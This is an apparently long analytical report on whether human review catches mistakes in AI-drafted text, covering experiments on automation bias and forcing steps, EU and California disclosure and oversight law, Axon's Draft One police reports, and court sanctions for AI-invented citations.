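In one experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right for three quarters of the meals. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

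When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People given a forcing step followed the advice 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without any AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, so the forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

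Across all the meals, however, people found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). They must have lost most of what they gained on meals where the AI was wrong by doing worse on meals where it was right, presumably because they rejected some good advice. Participants also tended to handle bad advice better with the designs they liked and trusted less, which gives software companies a reason not to adopt those designs.

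The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking went from 2% to 11% correct on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. Everyone else went from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

### Asking for a reason

Tao and colleagues tested a forcing step on writing in an American university course on data science. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1 then made eight suggestions for each proposal, and the researchers had instructed it to make four of them flawed:

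- a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references
- an irrelevant source of data
- an illogical interpretation of possible results
- a structure that put the hypothesis after a long background section

The other four suggestions were sound and covered the same aspects of the proposal. Everyone saw a note that "AI generated content can include mistakes". Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Another group could accept all the suggestions, reject them all or choose some.

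| Group | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Gap | Students who accepted all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only (65 students) | 81% | 65% | 16 points | 30.8% |
| Decision and reason (64 students) | 86% | 41% | 45 points | 15.6% |
| Accept-all option (62 students) | – | – | – | 32.3% |

Having to give reasons widened the gap between students' acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions by 29 percentage points. Students who gave reasons accepted fewer of every kind of flawed suggestion, averaging about 1.6 of the four, compared with 2.6 for students who only made decisions. They had evidently not just become more suspicious of AI, because they accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, though that increase could be due to chance.

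Extra clicks alone don't seem to make people more selective. About as many students accepted every suggestion when they had to click through eight separate decisions as when they could accept them all with one click. For the one-click group, only the initial choice is usable, because a configuration fault prevented students who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion. There are therefore no figures for individual suggestions in that group.

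Many of the reasons were shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions because they were "worth adding" or because "extra evidence" is "always nice", and some repeated the benefits described in the suggestion. A common reason for rejecting a suggestion was that it was unnecessary. Some students gave the same three-word reason for every flawed suggestion.

Students sometimes made the correct decision for poor reasons. Their most common objection to the made-up theory was that it contradicted their hypothesis or had nothing to do with it. Of the 24 students who said this, 18 gave no other reason, and they would presumably have accepted a made-up theory that fit their hypothesis. Only 14 students questioned whether the theory was true or real, including one who looked for it and suspected that the journal didn't exist either.

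It is therefore unclear why the requirement worked. Having to write a reason may prompt students to think, but it also slows them down and gives them a clue that some suggestions should be rejected. Tao and colleagues propose comparing it with a writing task of the same length that involves no evaluation. They didn't assess whether the revised proposals were better, and half of all the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would meet in ordinary use.

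### Asking more questions

The evidence that asking people several questions helps more than asking one is poor. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. Depending on the group, participants had to identify assumptions behind steps in the plan, consider what would happen if a key step changed, do both, or do neither.

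People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty output least often, and those who considered "what if" questions accepted it most often. Neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions, and answering both kinds did not help further. Participants still rated the combination most helpful.

Even the advantage of looking for assumptions is doubtful. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Ghosh and colleagues found that the group that looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of judging the output correctly that people who answered no questions had. The adjusted analysis also reverses the finding that tasks with errors were harder, so it may code correct answers the wrong way round.

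In their interviews with 12 other people, participants often went back to the source material while answering the questions, including some who had barely looked at it before. A question such as "Which line of the record supports this dose?" might therefore work better than a general request to reflect, because nobody can answer it properly without opening the record.

### Highlighting likely errors

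Software can also direct attention to particular words. In the translation experiment by Sarti and colleagues, 18 of the 24 professionals saw highlights on the machine translation. The highlights marked words that other translators had changed, that a trained error detector had flagged, or for which the translation model had high uncertainty.

| Source of the highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors edited |
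|---|---|---|
| No highlights | – | 44% |
| Other translators' changes | 65% | 63% |
| Trained error detector | 62% | 60% |
| Translation model's uncertainty | 100% | 60% |

Highlighting helped, but marking every planted error worked no better than marking fewer than two thirds of them. Translators changed only 20–37% of the highlighted text, so they had good reason to ignore some of the marks. One called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". Most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, though judging by the figures, the highlights seem to have done so.

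Highlighting parts of a draft could lead people to stop reading the rest. On social media posts, Dutch translators with highlights changed 7–11% of the unmarked text, while those without highlights changed 15–17% of the same passages. The pattern was reversed for Italian translators, who changed 13–18% of the unmarked text with highlights and 4–7% without. There were only three translators for each language and type of highlight, so personal habits could explain much of this. Changing less text also doesn't prove that a translator read less of it.

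Highlights could make people overlook errors that the detector misses. The trained detector missed one planted error, an addition to the text, in both languages. All six translators without highlights edited it, but only half of those using the detector did. However, 25% of the detector's users edited a wrong acronym that the detector also missed, and nobody without highlights did.

Whether highlights help overall depends on how many errors they mark and how carefully people still read the rest:

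errors noticed = *m* × *d₁* + (1 − *m*) × *d₂*

Here *m* is the share of errors that the software marks, *d₁* is the chance that the reader notices a marked error, and *d₂* is the chance that the reader notices an unmarked one. Suppose a reader without highlights notices half the errors, and the software marks 60% of them, of which the reader notices 80%. Highlights then help as long as the reader still notices more than 5% of the unmarked errors. If the software marks only 30%, the reader has to notice more than about 37% of the unmarked ones. Readers therefore have to check unmarked text much more carefully when the detector is weak. Highlights are also poorly suited to omissions, because there is no text to mark where advice is missing.

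### Suggesting specific edits

Software that marks parts of a draft can also suggest corrections. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) tested this with 188 people who had just told a chatbot about using AI in job interviews. Of these, 62 could edit the transcript freely. Another 60 could also edit freely, but the software underlined personal details, such as names and places, and offered to replace them with a placeholder or vaguer wording.

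With this guidance, 95.48% of manual edits reduced the amount of personal data. Without it, only 19.23% did, while 69.23% made no difference and 11.54% added personal data. Some people edited the draft to give a fuller answer. Overall, guided editing removed 41.2% of the personal details, and unguided editing increased them by 2.6%.

The unguided percentages correspond to 5, 18 and 3 edits out of 26. The option to edit was enough to make people feel in control of their privacy. Those who could edit freely hardly edited at all, but they reported almost the same sense of control (3.92 out of 5) as the guided group (4.08).

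These participants were editing their own words, not an AI draft, and nearly all the guided group's edits came from accepting suggestions. The experiment shows that people will act on specific, convenient proposals, but it doesn't show that they judge them well. To test their judgement, the researchers would have needed to include some bad suggestions, as Tao and colleagues did. The guided group also left more than half of the personal details in place. Some participants may have been happy to share them, and the software may have missed others.

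### A second model as checker

A second model can look for evidence that a busy editor would otherwise skip. *GenAudit* (2024) describes an interface that shows generated text beside its source document. The user can click any sentence to have it checked, jump to the supporting passage, and accept or reject a proposed correction. This makes consulting the source quicker, which should help editors catch plausible but wrong details.

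*Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes a text editor for writing whose facts may not be in any document the writer has. It warns the writer when a suggested change introduces new information and can generate search queries to verify it. Someone else can then audit the finished document, which shows the AI's new information in yellow and its other contributions in grey. Because the auditor hasn't been working on the draft, they may notice errors the writer missed.

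Both designs start from what the model wrote, so they are better suited to finding unsupported claims than omissions. A checker would have to start from the source and look for each point in the draft to notice that the note left out a patient's breathlessness. It would also need clinical judgement to notice missing advice, and Stanford's automated checker for patient replies often missed such problems.

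Adding an AI checker gives the person more AI output to judge. If they accept its corrections as readily as they accepted the draft, the quality of the final text depends on the two models. The text could still improve if the models make different mistakes, but the person would contribute little.

### Forming a view before seeing the draft

In Vicente and Matute's experiments, practising a task alone did not protect people from bad advice, but after practising they saw the AI's labels on new samples before judging them. Committing to an answer on each item before seeing the AI's is a stronger remedy, because the person then has something to compare with the AI's answer. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, answering first worked about as well as having to wait for the advice or ask for it.

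People who try a task themselves first still often trust AI when they shouldn't. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered alone first, and those who then saw plain advice followed 56% of the bad advice on the logic questions. The British writers also wrote first and still left most of the AI paragraphs unchanged, though they might have edited even less if they hadn't.

Writing a short note before opening an AI draft might help doctors most in catching omissions. An oncologist who first writes "needs to come in today" can then check whether the draft says so. A few words might be enough, and would take much less time than writing a full reply. An experiment could test this by asking half of the doctors to write such a note, then counting how many missing instructions each group restored.

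Writers using inline suggestions could similarly finish a paragraph before turning them on. The assistants that shifted people's opinions offered text whenever the writer paused, so waiting would give writers time to choose their own topics. The autocomplete experiments did not test this delay.

### The cost in time and the evidence from ordinary work

In a study by Tao and colleagues, students who did not accept every suggestion took a median of 297 seconds to decide on all eight with reasons and 121 seconds without, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. Giving reasons prevented roughly one flawed suggestion per student, so avoiding each one took about three extra minutes.

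That is worthwhile when half of the suggestions are flawed. If only 5% were flawed and the acceptance rates stayed the same, avoiding one flawed suggestion would take about half an hour. An organisation could save time by asking for reasons only where a mistake would be serious, such as for a change to a dose.

Even a short delay can cancel out the time a draft saves. Clinicians in Groningen saved only about four seconds on each draft they kept, so a 30-second wait would have made using a draft slower than writing from scratch.

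| Remedy | Extra time | Closest test to ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | A few seconds to read | A classroom study cited by Bo and colleagues, in which students relied less on wrong guidance |
| Compulsory wait | 30 seconds per answer | Paid online participants |
| Written reasons | About 22 seconds per suggestion | An ungraded exercise in a real course |
| Questions about assumptions | Time to answer them, with no significant rise in reported workload | Paid online participants |
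| Highlighted errors | Often slower on medical abstracts, often faster on social media posts | Professional translators using purpose-built software |
| Suggested privacy edits | A click for each accepted change | Paid online participants editing their own answers |
| Second model as checker | Time to read its evidence and judge its corrections | Stanford's checks of real drafts, outside the clinicians' workflow |
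| Own view first | Time to form and record it | Paid online participants |

Some teachers already require written reasons without waiting for more evidence. Tao and colleagues cite a report of Australian lecturers who require 50 to 75 words explaining each decision to use AI output. At 40 words a minute, typing explanations for eight suggestions would take 10 to 15 minutes.

The largest gap in the evidence is what happens after the novelty wears off. Most of these experiments lasted a single session, and the translators' main task took two weeks. Some students were repeating the same reason within eight decisions, so a clinician who has to justify every draft for a year may well start pasting in a stock phrase. An employer could test whether reviewers are still checking carefully by planting a few harmless errors in the drafts each month and recording how many they catch.

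## What does the law accept as human review of an AI text?

The European Union and California each have a law that requires organisations to tell readers when AI produced certain kinds of text, unless a person has reviewed the text first. Neither law requires a test of whether reviewers catch mistakes.

Review therefore leaves readers unable to tell whether a text without a label is a person's own work, an AI draft that an expert checked line by line, or an AI draft that someone approved without reading.

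There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Someone reading a storm warning mainly needs to know whether it is right, and if a competent person has checked it, it matters less who or what wrote the first draft. A publisher that wants to avoid the label also has a reason to pay for proper review. But it has the same reason to claim a review that never took place, so the exemption's value depends largely on what counts as review and who can verify it.

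### Which texts the European rule covers

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires an organisation to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if the organisation publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The organisation is exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The article does not require review, since a publisher can disclose the use of AI instead.

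The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain these terms. A text is "published" if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it. An AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision is covered, and so is an AI-edited article comparing diets for people with a particular disease. Private correspondence, even for work, and texts on a company's internal network are not covered.

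Much of the evidence on editing therefore concerns texts that Article 50(4) doesn't cover. The Groningen clinician's reply about the stool sample was private correspondence, and clinic notes aren't published either. The article wouldn't require a hospital to label such texts even if nobody reviewed them.

### What the Commission counts as review

The Act doesn't define human review or editorial control, so the Commission's interpretation matters a great deal. Points 133 to 138 of its guidelines require much more than the option to edit.

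Human review is the "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by at least one person with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has and uses the authority to approve, change or reject the text for substantive reasons. It includes checking facts and making sure that sources are trustworthy.

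The European Commission also lists what does not qualify:

- checking only spelling or grammar
- having an editorial policy, without evidence that anyone applied it
- using software to do the reviewing
- approving a text quickly without engaging with its substance

In one example, a second AI system reviews and edits AI-written articles, and a human editor then superficially checks the grammar. The publisher still has to label those articles.

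The exception also stops applying if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. A publisher could easily lose it by accident, because a model asked only for grammar edits can change what a text claims, as one did with the student's essay on self-driving cars. An editor who approves an article and then has AI correct the grammar would need to compare the two versions before publishing. Translation raises the same problem, because in the Commission's example of an acceptable AI translation, a person has reviewed the translation even though a human wrote the original article.

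Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The publisher should make the name and contact details of the responsible person or organisation easy to find, for example in a website's terms and conditions. A reader can then find out whom to complain to without learning that AI wrote the text.

One of the Commission's examples of acceptable review is less clear. In it, an official approves AI-generated public safety warnings before an agency sends them out. Cursory approval does not qualify, so the official must presumably examine the warning's content, but the example doesn't include that step.

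This standard governs how people review. A conscientious reviewer can meet it and still miss errors, so meeting it is not the same as effective oversight. That gap is reasonable, because no publisher can promise to catch everything. A bigger weakness is that fact-checking does little to find omissions, such as a missing warning in a health article.

### How binding the guidelines are

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The binding text refers only to "a process of human review or editorial control", as EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* shows. A publisher could argue in court that reading a text attentively is a process of human review, even without fact-checking.

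Member states must still take the Commission's guidelines into account when they enforce the rules on penalties, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two.

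### What the code of practice asks deployers to document

Publishers can also sign a voluntary code, which appeared on 10 June 2026. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, distinguish between media companies that already follow editorial standards and everyone else. The media companies may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need an internal policy that includes:

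- the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility
- an overview of the staff and procedures they use for review before publication

They do not have to document the review of any individual text. They may record more about the review if they wish.

The guidelines require someone to examine the substance of the text, so a publisher can't rely on an editorial policy alone, but that policy is most of what the code requires a publisher to write down. If a regulator asks about a particular article, a signatory to the code can show who was responsible and how review normally works, but may have no evidence that anyone reviewed that article.

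There are good reasons for requiring so little. A small organisation may not have time to document every review, and a government that could demand a log of every editorial decision would have worrying power over the press. Bontcheva and colleagues state that the commitment must not affect media freedom or the protection of journalists' sources.

If the Commission has assessed a code as adequate, authorities will focus on whether signatories follow it. Publishers that haven't signed must show in some other way that they comply, and will probably face more detailed questions. But according to the European Union's amending regulation, such codes create no presumption that a signatory has complied with the law. A signatory could follow the code and still be fined for publishing an unlabelled text that nobody had properly reviewed.

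### California's "read and reviewed"

California's law covers many of the private messages that Article 50(4) leaves out. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must disclose that AI generated it and give clear instructions for contacting a human. Messages about billing and appointments are exempt.

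Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law defines eight terms, including "artificial intelligence", "clinic" and "physician's office", but not "read" or "reviewed". It also doesn't require the provider to open the patient's record, check any facts or document the review.

Courts usually try to give every word in a law some effect, so "reviewed" should mean something more than "read". A patient's lawyer might argue that it means comparing the message with the patient's record, while a hospital might say it means deciding whether the message is fit to send. The wording allows either interpretation.

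The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024), written while the bill was still before the legislature, lists the exemption for reviewed messages among the bill's June amendments. But it also describes another option, a disclaimer stating that AI generated a message and a human reviewed it. The disclaimer was probably left over from an earlier version of the bill, and the enacted law does not include it.

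The abandoned wording would have given patients both pieces of information. It would also have suited the bill's stated purpose better, since the bill's author worried that patients struggle to understand who they are communicating with. Patients may be as mistaken about this when a doctor spends ten seconds on an AI draft as when no one reviews it. But "reviewed by a human" could reassure patients more than a ten-second review deserves.

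A health facility that breaks the law may have to pay up to $25,000 per violation, according to Wrigley's *California AB 3030*. The Medical Board, which handles violations by most physicians, expected only minor enforcement costs from complaints. That seems realistic, because a patient who receives a message without a disclaimer has little reason to suspect that AI wrote it.

### Oversight of high-risk systems

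EU law requires human involvement in "high-risk" AI systems, which include software that sifts job applications. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines contain no exemption for keeping a human in the loop. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The law firm Arthur Cox says this is because a human can't change the purpose or the area for which the system is intended.

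According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

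Laws rarely name a cognitive bias, and the psychology behind this one is sound. But the article requires only that the system enable people to stay aware of the bias, and the experiments with warnings and disclaimers suggest that awareness alone often changes little. The Act also doesn't mention anchoring.

Automation bias also depends on working conditions. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes. A software company can put a warning on a recruiter's screen, but the recruiter's employer decides whether 200 applications have to be finished by five o'clock. Article 26 does require the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

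Article 14 is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each missed half of all false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, a quarter would get past both. In practice, their mistakes would probably overlap, because both would see the same convincing match. The law exempts police, border and asylum work where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

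Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendments did not change its wording.

| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

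Systems in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of existing systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Commission can limit the requirements for some regulated products if other EU laws protect people equally well.

### Twenty seconds and a comma

Suppose a doctor opens an 80-word AI draft about a new blood pressure drug, reads it for 20 seconds, corrects a comma and approves it. The draft states the drug is safe to take with grapefruit juice. At 250 words a minute, 20 seconds is enough to read every word once but not to look anything up.

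Spending the same 20 seconds on an AI text has different legal consequences depending on where the text goes. For Article 14, the table replaces the doctor with a recruiter who handles an AI assessment of a job applicant the same way.

| Standard | Use of the draft | Is the review enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(4), under the Commission's guidelines | Advice on a hospital's public website | Probably not, because the doctor corrected punctuation and looked up no facts |
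| Article 50(4), on its wording alone | The same advice | Arguable, because the Act doesn't define human review |
| Code of practice | The same advice | The hospital needs a review policy but no record of this review |
| AB 3030 | A reply to a patient in California | The doctor read it, but whether the doctor "reviewed" it is open to argument |
| Article 14, once it applies | An assessment of a job applicant | The article sets no standard for a single review; the recruiter must have been able to understand and override the assessment |

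The answer under the guidelines is only "probably not" because 20 seconds can be enough for an expert. The Indian eye surgeons spent about that long on each draft they didn't edit, and their answers were still rated well. A doctor who knows the drug well might recognise at once whether the grapefruit claim is true. It is unclear from the guidelines whether checking a fact from memory counts as fact-checking.

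The comma correction is almost no evidence that the doctor verified the claim, because a doctor who was not paying attention could have made the same correction. The draft would still count as edited in a measured edit rate.

### Records that could distinguish review from a claim of review

Organisations often have little evidence of human oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that point to an organisational chart as proof. A chart shows who is supposed to review a text, which is roughly what the code of practice requires.

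A regulator would need better records to judge the doctor's review:

| Record | What it would show about the doctor | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Name and signature | Who approved the draft | They look the same after a careful review and a careless one |
| Edit log | One corrected comma | A good draft may need no substantive edits |
| Time on screen | 20 seconds | An expert may need no longer, and someone could leave a draft open while making coffee |
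| List of claims, with the source used to check each one | No source for the grapefruit claim | The doctor could fill it in later or copy it from another review |
| Results on planted errors | How often the doctor catches mistakes in general | They don't show what happened with this draft |

The list of claims and sources would be the most useful record for an individual text. For the grapefruit claim, it might name the page of the drug's official product information that the doctor consulted, so a regulator could check whether that page supports the claim. Automatic timestamps would make it harder to fill in the list after a complaint. Reviewers should also be able to record that they relied on their own knowledge, or experts would have to look up facts they already know just to have a source to list.

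For reviewers who handle many texts, planted errors would add evidence of how many mistakes they catch. If a doctor misses all ten planted errors, a regulator can be 95% confident that the doctor catches fewer than about 26% of similar errors. A doctor who catches all ten probably catches more than 74%. The planted errors would have to resemble the model's real mistakes, and the organisation would have to remove any the reviewer missed before publishing the texts.

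The publisher should also keep the AI draft, the version the reviewer approved and the version it published. Comparing the last two would reveal any changes made after sign-off. Some rules on AI-drafted police reports already require departments to keep drafts.

Even good records help only if a regulator has a reason to ask for them. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach of Article 50, but readers are unlikely to suspect an unlabelled article. Hidden marks in the text could help. The AI Act requires providers of generative AI to make their output detectable by machines, and human review by the publisher does not remove that duty. Providers that sign the code will put an invisible watermark in all but very short texts, though they may let only verified experts use the tool that detects it in ordinary text.

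If the watermark survives editing, an expert could find it in an unlabelled health article and alert the regulator. The watermark wouldn't show whether anyone had reviewed the article, but the regulator could then ask for the list of claims and sources. A newspaper could hand over only the entries for that article, with the names of confidential sources removed.

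## Does human sign-off add control, or only move the responsibility?

A regulator who asks for evidence of review may receive only a signature. Critics argue that such a signature gives a model's output the standing of human work even though the signer had no real control over it.

Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a Guardian report on an English case of serious assault. The investigating police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim personal statement that would "make a judge or reader weep". Such statements are supposed to tell the court, in the victim's own words, how a crime has affected them. The Court of Appeal dismissed the offender's challenge to a four-year sentence, but the judges said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way.

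### Four premises and a missing one

As an argument, the laundering charge has four premises:

1. The model wrote most of the text.
2. Review changed little.
3. Readers give the text the credence they would give a person's own work.
4. If the text is wrong, the person who signed it takes the blame.

The conclusion that sign-off adds credibility and moves responsibility without adding control needs a fifth premise, that the reviewer would have let a serious mistake through. Making few changes doesn't establish this, because a careful reviewer also changes little when the drafts are good. The premise is plausible for replies to patients, since 20 physicians in a simulation missed two thirds of the flawed drafts. It is much less plausible for dictated notes, where transcriptionists and physicians together removed more than 95% of the significant errors.

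When people start from a full draft, models write most of the words (about 76% in the experiment with letters to constituents), but the share of words is a poor guide to who supplied the content. Dictation software types every word of a clinic note, yet the content comes from the doctor. How much reviewers change also depends on the task. The British writers left 77% of the AI paragraphs about their own politics untouched, which fits the charge that sign-off only moves responsibility far better than the dictated notes do.

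In one experiment, readers trusted AI-assisted writers slightly more, but readers' trust matters most where a signature has legal force. An invented case is more serious in a signed ruling than in a lawyer's brief, because in a ruling it can be part of the reason somebody loses. A database of court decisions about AI-invented material, kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Charlotin, includes an April 2026 decision that annulled a Quebec arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on nonexistent authorities.

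If someone finds a mistake, the signer usually gets the blame, but not always. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. The judge fined only two of them. The third, who had received the brief at the last minute, avoided a fine even though he took responsibility for its errors.

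### Moral crumple zones and Green's critique

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where people blame a human who had limited control over an automated system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with, because automation usually did the flying. Public accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors.

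The term "crumple zone" fits some signers better than others. A lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes, so blaming the lawyer for an invented one is usually fair. A clinician with a full inbox who checks a note after the software has deleted the recording is in a position closer to that of the pilots. The term does not fit the officer who used Copilot, because that officer wrote the instructions.

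Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it only then. The policies still make flawed algorithms easier to adopt, Green argues, because having a human in the process reassures the public and lets agencies and vendors blame front-line staff. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case before it went ahead.

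Green's evidence comes largely from predictions and risk scores, which give a person much less to check than a written draft does. The success with dictated notes therefore counts against extending his first claim to all AI drafts, but his proposal about evidence applies well to them. Before buying drafting software, a police department could give officers drafts with realistic mistakes and count how many they catch. It should also count the mistakes in reports that officers write themselves, so that it judges both by the same standard.

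### How an officer signs a Draft One report

Draft One is a product of Axon, the company that makes Tasers and many American police body cameras. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a first-person report. In minor cases, a police report is often the only account of events apart from the defendant's. A public defender quoted by the California Senate complained that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

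According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer chooses the recordings, can type or dictate further details, and then receives a draft. Where the audio lacks necessary information, the draft has a bracketed blank for the officer to fill in. Before submitting the report, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it in detail and believe it matches their recollection. The default wording also commits them to testify to the report's accuracy if needed. Axon tells officers that careful review is "YOUR responsibility".

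In *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (2024), Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describes two safeguards, the blanks and an optional setting that plants silly sentences in the draft. He quotes Axon's chief executive conceding that most agencies said they wouldn't use that setting. The current guide also has an optional minimum amount of editing.

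| Safeguard | What the officer must do | How to satisfy it without checking the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Bracketed blanks | Leave none in the report | Delete them |
| Planted sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels | Remove them all | Skim for anything absurd |
| Minimum change | Change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words | Move some text, because moved words count as changed |
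| Signed statement | Type a name | Type a name |

The planted sentences probably make some officers read more of the draft. But a planted sentence about squirrels is much easier to spot than a plausible mistake. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the example of someone who says "yeah" only to show that they are listening. A draft might turn that into agreement, or even a confession.

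The minimum-edit setting is a worse safeguard because it applies to accurate drafts too. With a 10% threshold, an officer who receives a correct 400-word draft has to change 40 words, and each unnecessary edit may introduce an error. The setting also makes the edit rate useless as evidence of review, since every submitted report will meet the threshold.

Another setting comes close to creating a moral crumple zone. When a department creates a new user role in Axon's system, people in that role can read the transcript and use Draft One, but by default they cannot watch the video. Unless the department changes this default, an officer in such a role may have to vouch for a report without being able to replay the incident.

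Even an officer with full access may have trouble checking a draft against their memory. Stanley warns that reading an account of an event can change what a person remembers about it. The officer's recollection used to be separate evidence from the camera footage, but reading a report based on the footage can make the recollection depend on it. The officer might then sincerely sign a statement that the report matches their recollection, even though the draft helped form that recollection.

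### The draft that nobody kept

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation of Draft One, based on public records from police agencies and Axon's materials. The software did not store the AI draft. An officer could copy the edited text into the police department's records, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. After that, the only way to tell which words came from the officer and which from the model was to ask the officer.

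An Axon product manager said the company had designed it that way to avoid "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. In American criminal cases, prosecutors must give the defence evidence that may help the defendant, and Stanley argues that this could include the AI draft. Another Axon representative replied that police officers using a word processor had never had to save every version of a report.

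That comparison is reasonable for an officer's successive edits, but it doesn't cover the first draft, which somebody else's software wrote. Without that draft, an officer may take the blame for a sentence the model invented, or, as EFF points out, an officer caught lying may claim that the AI wrote the false part. The missing draft also prevents anyone from measuring whether review works. Zhou and colleagues could count the errors that physicians removed from dictated notes only because they had every version.

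Axon's *FAQ* describes a programme that compares drafts with submitted reports and summarises officers' edits so the company can improve the software.

### What Utah and California require

Two states passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025. According to EFF, Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on the report and a certification by the officer that they checked it for accuracy. California's SB 524, which the governor signed that October, goes further. It requires:

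- a prominent statement that AI wrote all or part of the report, along with the name of each program used
- the officer's signature, verifying that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true
- the first AI draft, which the agency must keep for as long as it keeps the report
- a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on

Unlike the labelling exemptions for reviewed text, the California law requires both disclosure and human review. The label weakens the third premise of the laundering charge, because readers no longer have to assume that the officer wrote every word. The saved draft lets people test the second. But these provisions don't require anyone to compare the draft with the final report, so a department could keep thousands of drafts and never learn whether its officers correct them.

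In December 2025, according to the guide, Axon added a way to keep the original draft. The feature is available only to American agencies and is off by default, so an agency without a legal duty to keep drafts may never turn it on.

Draft One also works the officer's typed or dictated details into the saved draft without storing them separately. If that draft says a driver smelled of alcohol, and nobody mentioned it on the recording, the officer may have added it or the model may have made it up. The log would show only that the officer had supplied some extra details.

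### Does liability make people check?

Defenders of sign-off can reply that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result, and some evidence supports this. Clinicians facing more legal scrutiny reported putting more effort into their edits, and the three physicians who reviewed reports on patients' treatment checked everything because they were responsible for all of it.

Court filings are a good test of the reply because a lawyer signs each one personally, judges can punish mistakes, and anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. The first widely reported American case, *Mata v. Avianca*, ended in a $5,000 penalty in June 2023, so lawyers have had years of warning.

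A federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi once considered requiring lawyers to certify that a human had checked any AI text, but decided that existing rules were enough to deter misconduct. In February 2026, its chief judge wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem was "getting worse—not better" (Elrod, 2026). The court imposed a $2,500 fine on the only lawyer who had signed a brief containing 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements, both for these errors and for not being candid about them.

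The judges accepted that the lawyer learned of the mistakes only when the court pointed them out. People can't correct an error they don't suspect, which suggests that liability can prevent such mistakes only if it leads people to check even the citations that look right.

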